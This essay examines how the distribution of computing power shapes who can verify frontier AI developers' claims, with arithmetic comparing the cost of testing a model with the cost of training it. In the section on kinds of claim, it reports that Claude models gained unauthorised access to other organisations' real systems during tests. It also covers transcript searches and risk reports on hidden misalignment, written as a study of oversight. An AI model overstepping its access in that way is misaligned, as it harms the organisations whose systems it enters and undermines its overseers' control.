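# Computing Power and the Checking of Frontier AI Claims: Who Can Verify, and What Verification Costs

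## The argument that computing power influences who can check AI claims

Companies that develop artificial intelligence publish claims about what their models can do, how safely the models behave and how they were trained. Verifying a claim means gathering evidence that lets someone other than the developer judge whether it is true. Academics, auditors and government institutes attempt this, often with far less computing power than the developers they are checking. Brundage, Avin and colleagues argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that this difference can affect who can check which claims. Whether it does depends on the claim, because some claims take almost no computing power to check and others may take as much as the developer used to build the model.

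OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September 2026 that an internal AI system had proved that the standard equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that a smooth flow can break down. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI published a written argument and a version in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step of a proof. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that, according to the company, 10,000 AI agents (models that take many steps and use tools to complete a task) did the work in 88 hours.

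An outsider could check the theorem with a computer that can run Lean and a mathematician who can read the formal statement. The proof doesn't help check the claim that it was found in 88 hours, since it would look the same if ten agents had found it over a year. To check that claim, the outsider would need OpenAI's logs, or the internal model and enough computing power to repeat a run of up to 880,000 agent-hours, about a century of continuous work for a single agent. Even a successful repeat would only show that the proof could be found in 88 hours.

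### Basic terms

"Compute" is short for computing power and can refer to either the chips someone has available or the number of arithmetic operations a job uses. A modern AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training is the computation that sets those numbers, using data or trial and error. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often only parts of words, and developers charge outside customers by the token. Anyone who tests a model through the developer's paid remote interface, or API, is therefore buying compute, even if they own no chips.

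Verification also differs from evaluation, which is any test of a model's abilities or behaviour. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading developers, reserves "verification" for confirming a specific claim or commitment. Researchers can evaluate a model without checking any particular claim, and auditors can verify some claims, such as those about a company's release procedure, without running the model.

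The standard of proof for AI claims is usually modest. In the 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues call a claim verifiable if it is falsifiable and if evidence and arguments can bear on how likely it is to be true. Computer scientists use "formal verification" for a much stricter standard, a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property, and very few claims about AI models can meet it.

### The premises

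Fifty-nine authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes signed the 2020 report, which grew out of a workshop held the year before. Most of it concerns other ways of making developers' claims checkable, such as audits, incident sharing and logs. The argument about compute occupies two sentences and a footnote at the start of the part on hardware. Taken apart, it runs as follows:

1. Other things equal, more compute allows developers to build more powerful AI systems.
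2. The technical ability to verify claims about AI may itself need a non-negligible amount of compute.
3. So the distribution of compute can potentially influence who is in a position to verify certain claims.

The argument is qualified at almost every step. The influence is potential, it extends to "certain claims", and verification "may" need compute that is merely more than negligible. The argument does not imply that an outsider needs a supercomputer to check what a developer says.

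Premise 1 was open to dispute at the time. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how much progress in AI depends on large amounts of compute, and cite the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Rodney Brooks for differing views. But the argument depends more on premise 2. Premise 1 explains why the systems that most need checking tend to belong to whoever has the most compute. If someone learned to build equally powerful systems cheaply, outsiders could build and study their own, and the gap in compute would matter less.

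Let V be the compute that a particular check requires, and R the compute that a would-be verifier can own, rent or borrow. The verifier can carry out the check only if R ≥ V. When V is tiny, everyone has enough compute and its distribution makes no difference. When V is larger than anyone's R, no one can carry out the check. Between these extremes, the distribution of compute determines who can check a claim and who has to take the developer's word for it. Having enough compute is necessary but not sufficient, since a verifier may still lack time, staff, a sound method or access to the model.

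The argument's strength therefore depends on the size of V for the claims people care about, and Brundage and colleagues left the amounts of compute to future research. They hedge less carefully in their later passage on universities, where they write that academics have less compute than companies and that this limits how well outsiders can examine what developers say about their systems. That is a claim about the world in 2020, so it needs evidence about the actual values of R and V, which the two premises do not supply.

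### The footnote on training and running

A verifier does not have to retrain the model, and running a model takes less compute than training it, so it is not clear that verifiers will always need resources equal to the developer's. Brundage and colleagues raise this objection themselves in a footnote.

They give two reasons not to rely on this too heavily. By 2020, some models were already too large to run on one machine, so their users had to split them across several. A check may also take many runs, and the costs can add up even when each run is cheap.

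Detecting rare behaviour can take so many runs that a check is expensive even when each run costs only a few cents. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 10,000, and that the runs are independent. A tester who tries it 100 times has about a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the tester needs about 30,000 runs, the n at which (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ falls to 0.05. If the behaviour were ten times rarer, the tester would need about ten times as many runs.

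From this, Brundage and colleagues draw a "conservative assumption" that, other things equal, more compute would help the scrutiny of claims about large AI systems, though perhaps not in every case. The assumption is conservative because it claims very little; extra compute could hardly hurt. It leaves open how much compute helps compared with spending the same money on engineers, or on lawyers who negotiate better access to the model. Brundage and colleagues go on to recommend that governments fund compute for academics, while noting that governments should weigh the expense against other uses of public money. Knowing only that more compute would help gives governments little basis for that choice.

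By 2026 the same lead author was putting less emphasis on compute. Brundage and colleagues ask that auditors get enough compute for evaluations and re-runs, but they also ask for tools to inspect logs, technical help from the company, and enough time. They spend far more space on access to models, records and staff.

### Four uses for compute outside the developers

The 2020 report is more specific about what outsiders might do with the compute. They might, for example, build open alternatives to commercial systems. Developers still published much of their research then, so the obstacle for an outside group was often the compute needed to train a comparable model.

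Outsiders can also stress-test commercial models. They can do some of this remotely, by sending a model requests and studying the answers, which takes little compute. Brundage and colleagues expected a local copy to make testing easier and to reveal problems that remote testing misses, but a copy too large for one computer needs extra hardware.

They also suggest using AI to test AI, with automated tests that adapt to their results as they search for failures or hidden biases. Engineers were already applying one such method, adaptive stress testing, to the next generation of aircraft collision-avoidance software. In this method, a learning program looks for the most likely way a system will fail in a given scenario. Such searches may use more compute as the systems being tested grow more complex.

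The remaining use of computing power is to check claims about compute itself. When a developer reports how much computing a model took to train, an outside group can repeat the training and see whether the figure is accurate.

The footnote's point that inference takes less compute than training helps with only about half of this list. Building an open alternative requires training a model, as does checking a developer's figure for training compute by repeating the run. Local stress-testing needs only inference. Testing AI with AI needs mostly inference, possibly in very large volumes, plus some training if the tester is itself a learning program. Even a university with ample compute cannot stress-test a model locally if the developer will not provide a copy.

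### Four kinds of claim

The computation needed to check a claim depends on the kind of claim. Most claims that developers make about their models are of four kinds: abilities, safety and behaviour, training history, and results that come with their own proof.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, states that the model advances the frontier in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving. To check a claim like this about a model's abilities, an outsider runs the model on tasks and scores the results, often using a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks. The cost is mainly inference. But Fable, the configuration on general release, has safeguards that prevent certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Someone with access only to Fable cannot measure what the model could do in those fields with the safeguards off, however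 many tokens they can pay for.

Claims about safety and behaviour are often negative, stating that a model has not done something or will not do it, and checking a negative claim takes an extensive search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for similar cases. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no further case of similar or worse severity. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the set containing the fourth incident, which may partly explain why the later search was so broad. An outsider repeating the search would need the transcripts and enough computing power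 to run a model over several million of them.

Claims about training history concern which data the developer used, how much compute the run took, and what methods shaped the result. The Navier–Stokes announcement led to a dispute of this sort. Researchers at New York University and Anthropic alleged that OpenAI had capitalised on leaked details of their research, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026). Popular AI's *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (2026) reports that mathematicians working on closely related results had used OpenAI's coding products for months, including on unpublished drafts. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not access the mathematicians' specific private data, but in its initial account it could not rule out that de-identified data from their usage had helped improve its models. Popular AI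 adds that no evidence proves the private work trained the model behind the proof.

An outsider cannot settle a question like that by running the finished model. They would need either the training records or the means to train the model twice, with and without the disputed data, which takes compute on a developer's scale and the developer's own data. OpenAI's 88 hours concern inference, but they are similarly hard to check because the evidence is again in records on the developer's machines.

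Results that come with their own proof are the easiest to check. Finding a proof may take an enormous amount of compute, but checking it takes little and requires neither access to the model nor trust in its maker. The Lean version of the Navier–Stokes result establishes the theorem as stated in Lean, but it does not show that the written argument is sound. Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

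Hansen also shows that translating mathematical prose faithfully into a formal language is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in every case. Extra compute will therefore not remove the difficulty. However, the result concerns arbitrary texts. It is less worrying for a single theorem, because a mathematician can read the formal statement directly, and the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

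Developers can seldom put their other claims in this form. Brundage and colleagues judged in 2020 that techniques for proving properties of machine-learning models were at an early stage. The models were too large for the available methods, and it was hard to specify mathematically what a model should do.

### Narrow and general claims

Within any of these kinds, the resources a check requires depend on how much the claim covers. Brundage and colleagues write that a system's narrow properties are easier to verify than its general ones, but that the general ones tend to interest society more.

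If a developer claims that a named model scores 80% on a named benchmark under stated conditions, the model, tasks and scoring are all specified, so a checker can test the claim to within sampling error with a predictable amount of inference. The claim "this model is safe" has no such specification and covers every user, every request and every tool that somebody may later connect to the model. One serious failure can refute it, but no number of passed tests can establish it without a further argument that the results extend to situations the testers did not try.

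Developers who make general claims therefore tend to build them from smaller ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely in the models it covers. The phrase roughly means that a model has seriously wrong aims across most situations and nobody has noticed. The report supports this conclusion with four sub-claims. It argues that experience with earlier models and Anthropic's assessment of the current ones each make such misalignment unlikely. It also argues that experience with deliberately adversarial training processes and the nature of the training Anthropic actually used each make it "somewhat unlikely".

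An outsider with the models and enough compute for inference could repeat some of the tests in the assessment. Repeating the experiments with adversarial training would require training runs. The remaining two sub-claims rest largely on the company's records and experience. Someone who confirmed all four sub-claims would still have to judge whether two findings of "unlikely" and two of "somewhat unlikely" add up to "very unlikely". That judgement depends on how independent the four lines of evidence are, and compute has no bearing on it.

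The sample audit conclusions that Brundage and colleagues drafted in 2026 widen in scope in the same way as the level of assurance rises. At the lowest level, an auditor reports that a three-week evaluation through the API found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Two levels up, at a standard they did not think feasible in January 2026, the auditor confirms that the company has carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. The cyberattack finding requires three weeks, a competent team and a supply of tokens, while the statement about training runs requires continuous visibility into the company and an account of where its compute went. A reader who treats the cyberattack finding as a verdict on the whole company is judging the whole from a part, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error.

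## Who owns the computing power, and what has happened to outside scrutiny

Brundage and colleagues' claim about universities links a gap in compute to a loss of scrutiny. There are now good figures on the gap, but much less evidence on the loss of scrutiny, because hardly anyone has tried to measure it.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and models. The group measures compute in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match its peak operations per second.

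Companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so these figures are estimates. Epoch AI uses chip makers' reported revenue and estimated prices to calculate roughly how many chips were sold, then works out who bought them. Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI compute, has said that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest four or five customers. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among the individual companies, and compares the result with each company's capital spending. For example, analysts put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 11% in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during a rapid AI expansion. That seemed implausible, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of the 2025 share to about 13%.

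For *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI then runs a simulation that draws repeatedly from a plausible range for each uncertain quantity, and reports the median with the 5th and 95th percentiles. The simulation does not cover some gaps in the estimates. They leave out chips smuggled into China and put a significant minority of the world's compute in an "Other" category with no full breakdown. They also count chips from when the manufacturer records the sale, which can be months before the chips are running.

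Ownership is also a poor guide to who can run a large computation. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies instead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use separately, counting research, training and inference together:

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
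|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The estimate for OpenAI draws on the electrical capacity the company has disclosed, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The uncertainty intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies also use chips for advertising, search and other work, and do not publish how much goes to each.

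The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 at 12 to 16 million, depending on how long new chips take to install. On those figures, the five developers used 38% to 51% of it, which roughly fits the article's tentative conclusion that they probably used less than half. That share may change. In the article's deliberately naive illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, and their joint share rises from 20% to about 80% within five years.

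So around half or more of the world's AI compute was in use outside the leading developers, and some of it is for rent. The amount of compute a would-be verifier can get (R) therefore depends more on its budget than on who owns the chips. However, Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, and suspects that demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the main reason.

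### Governments, countries and universities

Public bodies used to own most of the largest machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers systems built for AI work, puts companies' share of those systems' total performance at under 40% in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The real shift may be larger, because companies are less likely than public bodies to publish details of their systems. Governments can rent time on companies' machines, though.

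The figures by country are less certain. As of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. Germany, Japan and France, long strong in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares. But the dataset covers only about 10–20% of global cluster performance, as the website *US vs China* notes, so a few large unreported sites could change the percentages. Chip production also points to a large American lead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It also includes an analysis of trade data that is consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia.

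Universities have far less computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips most AI work runs on) at a time. About 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Comparing four GPUs with OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents exaggerates the gap, since OpenAI's chips serve its whole research staff and around a billion users, but no reasonable correction would close it.

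Universities also differ widely in their resources. In the most recent year of a survey of American doctorate-granting computing departments, research spending rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million at the 90th percentile but barely moved at the 10th and 25th. Even on shared national machines, the universities with the most research activity used roughly three-quarters of the computing time between 2014 and 2023. A few well-funded departments may therefore be able to run checks that most others could not afford.

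### The compute divide in research

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of how this gap has affected research. Its data end around 2022, so it is best read as history. It uses a database of about 650 notable machine-learning models, selected for technical advances, historical importance or high citation counts. It excludes models that qualified only because many people used them, since that criterion favours companies. It counts a model as large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter among models of its time.

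Academic laboratories built about 65% of these large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up only of company researchers built around 81%. The gap was widest for large language and image models. The largest one from an academically led team, a protein model called ProtT5-XXL, used less than 1% of the compute of the largest company model, even though its makers could use a national laboratory's supercomputers.

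To see whether academics were leaving compute-intensive topics, Besiroglu and colleagues counted words that suggest heavy computing, such as "GPU", "billion" and "large-scale", in the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications. The publications dated from 2012 to 2021 and covered the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. A 10% rise in these words was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of a topic's papers written by academic-only teams. In language modelling, the share fell by 2.76%. The word list is noisy because it includes "memory", "size" and "days", which can appear in papers that needed little compute, but the researchers found a similar pattern with other reasonable lists.

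Companies may have entered topics that looked profitable and brought their compute with them, so the association does not show that compute pushed academics out. The number of academic papers may also have risen even as their share fell, because the whole field was growing.

The study also compared the hardware that authors reported at the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Groups with company authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other groups. This figure is best treated as rough, because the paper gives two sample sizes for the analysis (2,333 papers beside the chart and 519 in the methods section) and the researchers could work out the training compute for only 109 models.

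Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson had reported similar findings in the journal *Science* in 2023. According to Eastwood's summary for MIT's business school, *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, they found that companies built the largest models 96% of the time. In image recognition in 2021, company models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones, measured by the number of parameters as a stand-in for compute. They also found that about 70% of people with a new AI doctorate went to work in industry, up from about 20% two decades before.

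### From who builds to who scrutinises

These studies measured who builds models, who publishes and who employs the researchers. Neither counted how often outsiders tested a company's model or caught an error. Besiroglu and colleagues infer that models now receive less independent criticism. Their argument is roughly that companies build most of the compute-intensive models and share less of their work than academics do, so outsiders have less to test.

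There is some evidence that companies share less. In a sample of 565 NeurIPS papers, 94 presented new models, and the researchers checked whether the authors had released their code. They estimated that an all-academic team would release its code about 81% of the time, and an all-company team about 49%. The difference is large, but the sample is small and the result was only moderately significant (p = 0.035). Their claim that less sharing leads to less scrutiny rests on argument and on earlier writers who had made the same point.

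They also argue that academics are well placed to criticise because they have no stake in a product and are freer to publish bad news. Their example is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, after which one of its Google-employed authors reportedly lost her job. If independent critics matter this much, losing them would be serious. The argument gives a reason to expect a loss of scrutiny, but the study does not measure one.

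Claims about declining scrutiny have become less hedged over time. The study's title ends in a question mark, and its abstract says academia "will likely" play a smaller role in scrutiny, but its conclusion already describes "dwindling scrutiny" as a trend. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) cites the study as showing that unequal access to compute threatens independent scrutiny. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly write that universities face growing difficulty in questioning or reproducing proprietary models. They propose that universities stop competing to build frontier systems and concentrate on judging the quality of research. That division of labour would be sensible only if judging takes much less compute than building.

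### Newer measurements

Companies are building a growing share of notable AI models. They produced 87 of the 95 listed for 2025 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and universities produced one. But academics wrote 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, and the number of industry papers among each year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024.

Part of the explanation may be that companies have lost interest in conferences. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the industry-funded share of papers at top AI conferences fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022, and suggests that companies now prefer cheaper and quicker ways of announcing results. Such a shift makes outside checking harder for a reason that has little to do with compute: a brief announcement gives outsiders less to examine than a full paper.

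The papers that companies still publish are fairly well documented. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that, at five AI conferences since 2018, papers with industry authors have recorded the details needed for reproduction more often than academic papers have. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding on code, although the two studies counted different things. These company papers may also be essentially academic work by people with academic backgrounds, in which case they are little evidence of how companies document their commercial models.

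*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence on how much compute outside research takes. It covers 6,517 papers on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other developers adapt. The papers came from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. Academics led 4,851 of them and company researchers led 1,425. Accepted papers typically used four GPUs. Only studies of pre-training, the long first stage of training on general data, reported significantly more GPUs than other kinds of study. These made up 13.3% of the papers, while nearly half concerned inference.

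This suggests that academics can do a lot of research on large models with modest hardware. But only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used, and when the researchers surveyed authors about 140 papers, 46% said they had used more than they had reported. Published papers also exclude studies that nobody could afford to run, so the typical paper will look affordable however many important questions go unanswered.

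Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring scrutiny directly, in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* They examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 sources published after release, most of them from third parties. They scored each on how much detail it gave about seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 (none) to 3 (enough to understand the evaluation properly). Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

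Three features of the study limit what that difference shows. The researchers found third-party work by searching for evaluations of each subject, so a third party that reported nothing on bias was left out of the sample, whereas a developer that reported nothing on it scored zero. The scores measure how fully evaluations were reported, not how good the evaluations were. The study also excluded joint assessments by developers and bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, because they dealt with subjects such as biological weapons.

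Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that outside scrutiny has collapsed. Outsiders often do the most thorough published work on bias and harmful content, though they concentrate on popular models, especially American ones. The study has no comparable count of third-party work from before the compute gap opened, so it cannot show whether scrutiny has risen or fallen. There may be more outside evaluation than in 2015 and still too little for systems that a billion people use.

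### Other explanations for the gap

If academics scrutinise frontier models less than they should, a lack of compute is only one possible reason. A Brookings analysis also lists data and skilled people as sources of the companies' advantage, and universities would be weakened by people with AI doctorates moving into industry even if every department had a large cluster. These causes are hard to separate because companies recruit partly by offering compute and private data along with higher salaries. Large clusters also need specialist engineers, whom universities seldom employ. A grant that pays only for chips may therefore achieve less than its size suggests.

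Academics may also prefer other work. Besiroglu and colleagues note that companies gain from small improvements in well-explored areas, while academics look for new ideas, which often take less compute to pursue. Judging by its title, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of language-processing conferences, found that more hardware does not guarantee influence.

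Secrecy is probably the strongest rival explanation. According to Stanford HAI, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. In 2020, about as many models had open code as withheld code. More chips would not give a university the withheld code, but an outsider with enough compute can sometimes build a substitute for what a company will not share. Thompson told Eastwood that one way to audit a company's model for fairness is to build another model to compare it with, which takes resources.

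Many academics have turned to studying models that companies release. The number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference. In Hao and colleagues' later sample, the most-used models were Meta's Llama models, which are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Studying released models is real scrutiny, and it costs far less than training a comparable model. But companies decide which models to release, and a weakness that researchers find in Llama may be absent from a closed model or take a different form there.

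### Companies' reasons to examine their own models

A decline in academic scrutiny would matter less if companies examined their own models well. They have reason to, because a developer that understands where its model fails can build a more useful product. Developers can also see how their models behave among millions of real users, which academics usually cannot. Anthropic's search of its own transcripts is an example of such self-scrutiny.

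Besiroglu and colleagues doubt that these incentives are strong enough. Customers often cannot judge an AI system's risks, so they do not reliably reward the safer product. Regulators who understand the systems no better will struggle to write good rules. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, fall mostly on people who are not customers. A company that hopes to gain by releasing first also has a reason to cut testing short.

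Reuel and colleagues' interviews with ten developer representatives support some of this. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Companies tested heavily for offensive content, which can embarrass them, and gave less attention to bias. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Developers' reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, and one interviewee explained that the subject had become "touchy" and companies did not want to look bad. Ten interviews are a small sample, and they are weak evidence about smaller developers or those outside Europe and North America. But they suggest that companies look hardest for failures that would lose them customers or hurt their reputation, and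 may not publish what they find.

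## Why checking a model can cost far less than training it

An outsider who doubts a company's tests of its own model can repeat them without repeating the training. Brundage and colleagues made this point in a 2020 footnote but gave no figure. By two rules of thumb for estimating compute, even a large test may take less than a ten-thousandth of the arithmetic used to train the model.

### The arithmetic

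Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) worked out how many FLOP are needed to run a Transformer, the design behind almost all large language models. For every token it processes, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token.

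Training takes more computation than running the model because the computer must also work out how to change each parameter to reduce the model's errors. This extra step, the backward pass, takes about twice as much computation as first processing the token. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open-weight coding model, explains that the computer must calculate the effects of changing both the parameters and the inputs to each layer. Training therefore takes about 2N + 4N = 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for D tokens of training text.

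Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only the active parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, made this adjustment when it estimated the training compute of T5, an earlier model that uses half its parameters for each token.

The comparison between testing and training follows directly:

- Training on D tokens costs about 6ND FLOP.
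- A test that uses T tokens costs about 2NT FLOP.
- The test's share of the training compute is 2NT ÷ 6ND = T/(3D).

Compute per token grows in proportion to model size in both training and testing, so the ratio between them doesn't depend on how large the model is. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running the model. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, and an outsider tests it with 2.5 billion, enough for 250,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each. The training run takes as much compute as running 45 trillion tokens through the model, so the test takes about one part in 18,000 of the training compute.

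Many claims need a much smaller test than this. If a developer reports a score of 80% on a benchmark, 1,000 questions are enough to measure the score to within about 2.5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. At 10,000 tokens per answer, the test generates 10 million tokens, which takes one part in 4.5 million of the training compute. The number of questions depends on how precise the tester wants to be, not on how much the developer spent. If the developer trains its next model on ten times as much text, training takes ten times the compute, but measuring the new score takes no more questions than before.

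### What the formulas leave out

The ratio T/(3D) is rough, and several things it omits can change it by a factor of two or more. The least important is variation in the factor of 6. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training AI models, reports that the true factor for language models is typically between 5 and 8.

A larger omission is attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more computation per token as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues could leave it out because their models read only 1,024 tokens at a time, and the GPT-3 paper left it out because it was typically less than 10% of the total. By Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, attention increases the computation per token by a fraction n/(12d), where n is the length of the text in tokens and d is the model's width, the count of numbers that represent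 each token inside the model. For a width of 12,000, a text of 1,000 tokens adds less than 1%, while a text of 144,000 tokens doubles the computation. An agent that keeps a long history of its work in its input can therefore use more computation per token than training did, though newer designs reduce the computation attention needs.

The formula 6ND also covers only training on a fixed body of text. Developers now follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that one common method uses 10N of compute for each token of an attempt, made up of 2N to generate the token, 2N to run a reference copy of the model over it and 6N to update the model. Reinforcement learning therefore increases the compute needed for training relative to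 that needed for a test. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), notes that a chart from xAI's launch of its Grok 4 model suggested the company had spent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on the earlier training.

Developers also pay for experiments before the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. The shares for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went on things like trial runs, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Someone repeating only the final run could skip most of this spending, but a developer deciding whether it can afford outside tests should count all of it.

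The remaining technical adjustment favours training, because chips fall further short of their theoretical top speed when running a model than when training one. Denain and Wu assume that training achieves 15% to 35% of that speed. For reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, they give 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix.

Suppose the model in the worked example has 100 billion active parameters and is trained and tested on the kind of chip Denain and Wu assume, at $2 per chip-hour. At 25% of peak speed, training takes about 10 million chip-hours and costs $20 million. At 10% of peak speed, the test takes about 1,400 chip-hours and costs $2,800. The table shows the effect of each adjustment separately.

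| Adjustment to the worked example | Test as a share of training |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 18,000 |
| Factor of 5 or 8 in place of 6 | 1 in 15,000 or 1 in 24,000 |
| Test uses texts of 144,000 tokens (model width 12,000); training uses short ones | 1 in 9,000 |
| Reinforcement learning doubles the training compute | 1 in 36,000 |
| Chips reach 10% of peak in the test and 25% in training (share of cost) | 1 in 7,200 |
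| Final run is 9.6% to 22.6% of all research spending (share of cost) | 1 in 190,000 to 1 in 80,000 |

None of these adjustments comes close to making the test as expensive as the training.

A verifier who uses an API also pays the developer's price, which can be well above the cost of the computing. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or $50 per million. At that price, 2.5 billion tokens would cost $125,000, about 45 times the $2,800 above. Astra may be much larger than the imaginary model, so the difference may not all be profit. Sacra, a company that analyses private businesses, reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure. Since that spending covered more than serving customers, the average customer probably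 paid more than 1.7 times the cost of the compute they used.

### Longer answers, longer tasks and repeated runs

The argument that checking costs far less than training is weaker than it was in 2020, because T has grown. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Ord estimates that in the first such models, the training that taught them to reason added only about 1% to the cost of training, while their best results required around 30 times as many tokens per answer. With 30 times as many tokens and almost the same training cost, the test in the worked example would rise from one part in 18,000 of the training cost to about one part in 600.

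The tester can't get around this by making the model answer briefly. OpenAI published a chart showing that o1, its first reasoning model, improved from roughly 20% to 80% on a mathematics competition when given 100 times as much inference. A tester who could pay for only a hundredth of the developer's tokens might measure 20% and wrongly accuse the developer of inflating its 80% score. If the ability being tested were dangerous, a tester with too little money could conclude that the model lacks it, even though anyone who spent more would see it.

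Agents raise the cost of checking again, because one attempt at a task can take hours. METR, a nonprofit that measures what agents can do, rates models by the length of the tasks they complete half of the time, measured in human working time. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used one of METR's charts to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work they replace. On tasks that take a person 45 minutes, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour, or roughly $10 a task. On two-hour tasks it cost about $120 an hour, as much as a human engineer, or $240 a task, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much.

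These are 2025 models, and Ord has doubts about the data because the chart covered few models and METR's prices for the OpenAI ones were estimates that may have been several times too high. He calls the result moderate evidence that hourly costs rise as agents take on longer tasks. METR also spends more than a customer would, because it wants to find the best a model can do. It keeps adding tokens until performance stops improving, which it can confirm only by paying for extra tokens that don't help.

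Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, points out that total inference costs can rise because models use more compute on the same task or because people give them bigger tasks. A customer should worry much less about bigger tasks, since a person would also have charged more for them. But a verifier usually has no use for the software the agent writes, so paying for a week's worth of work gives it just one more pass or fail to add to its results.

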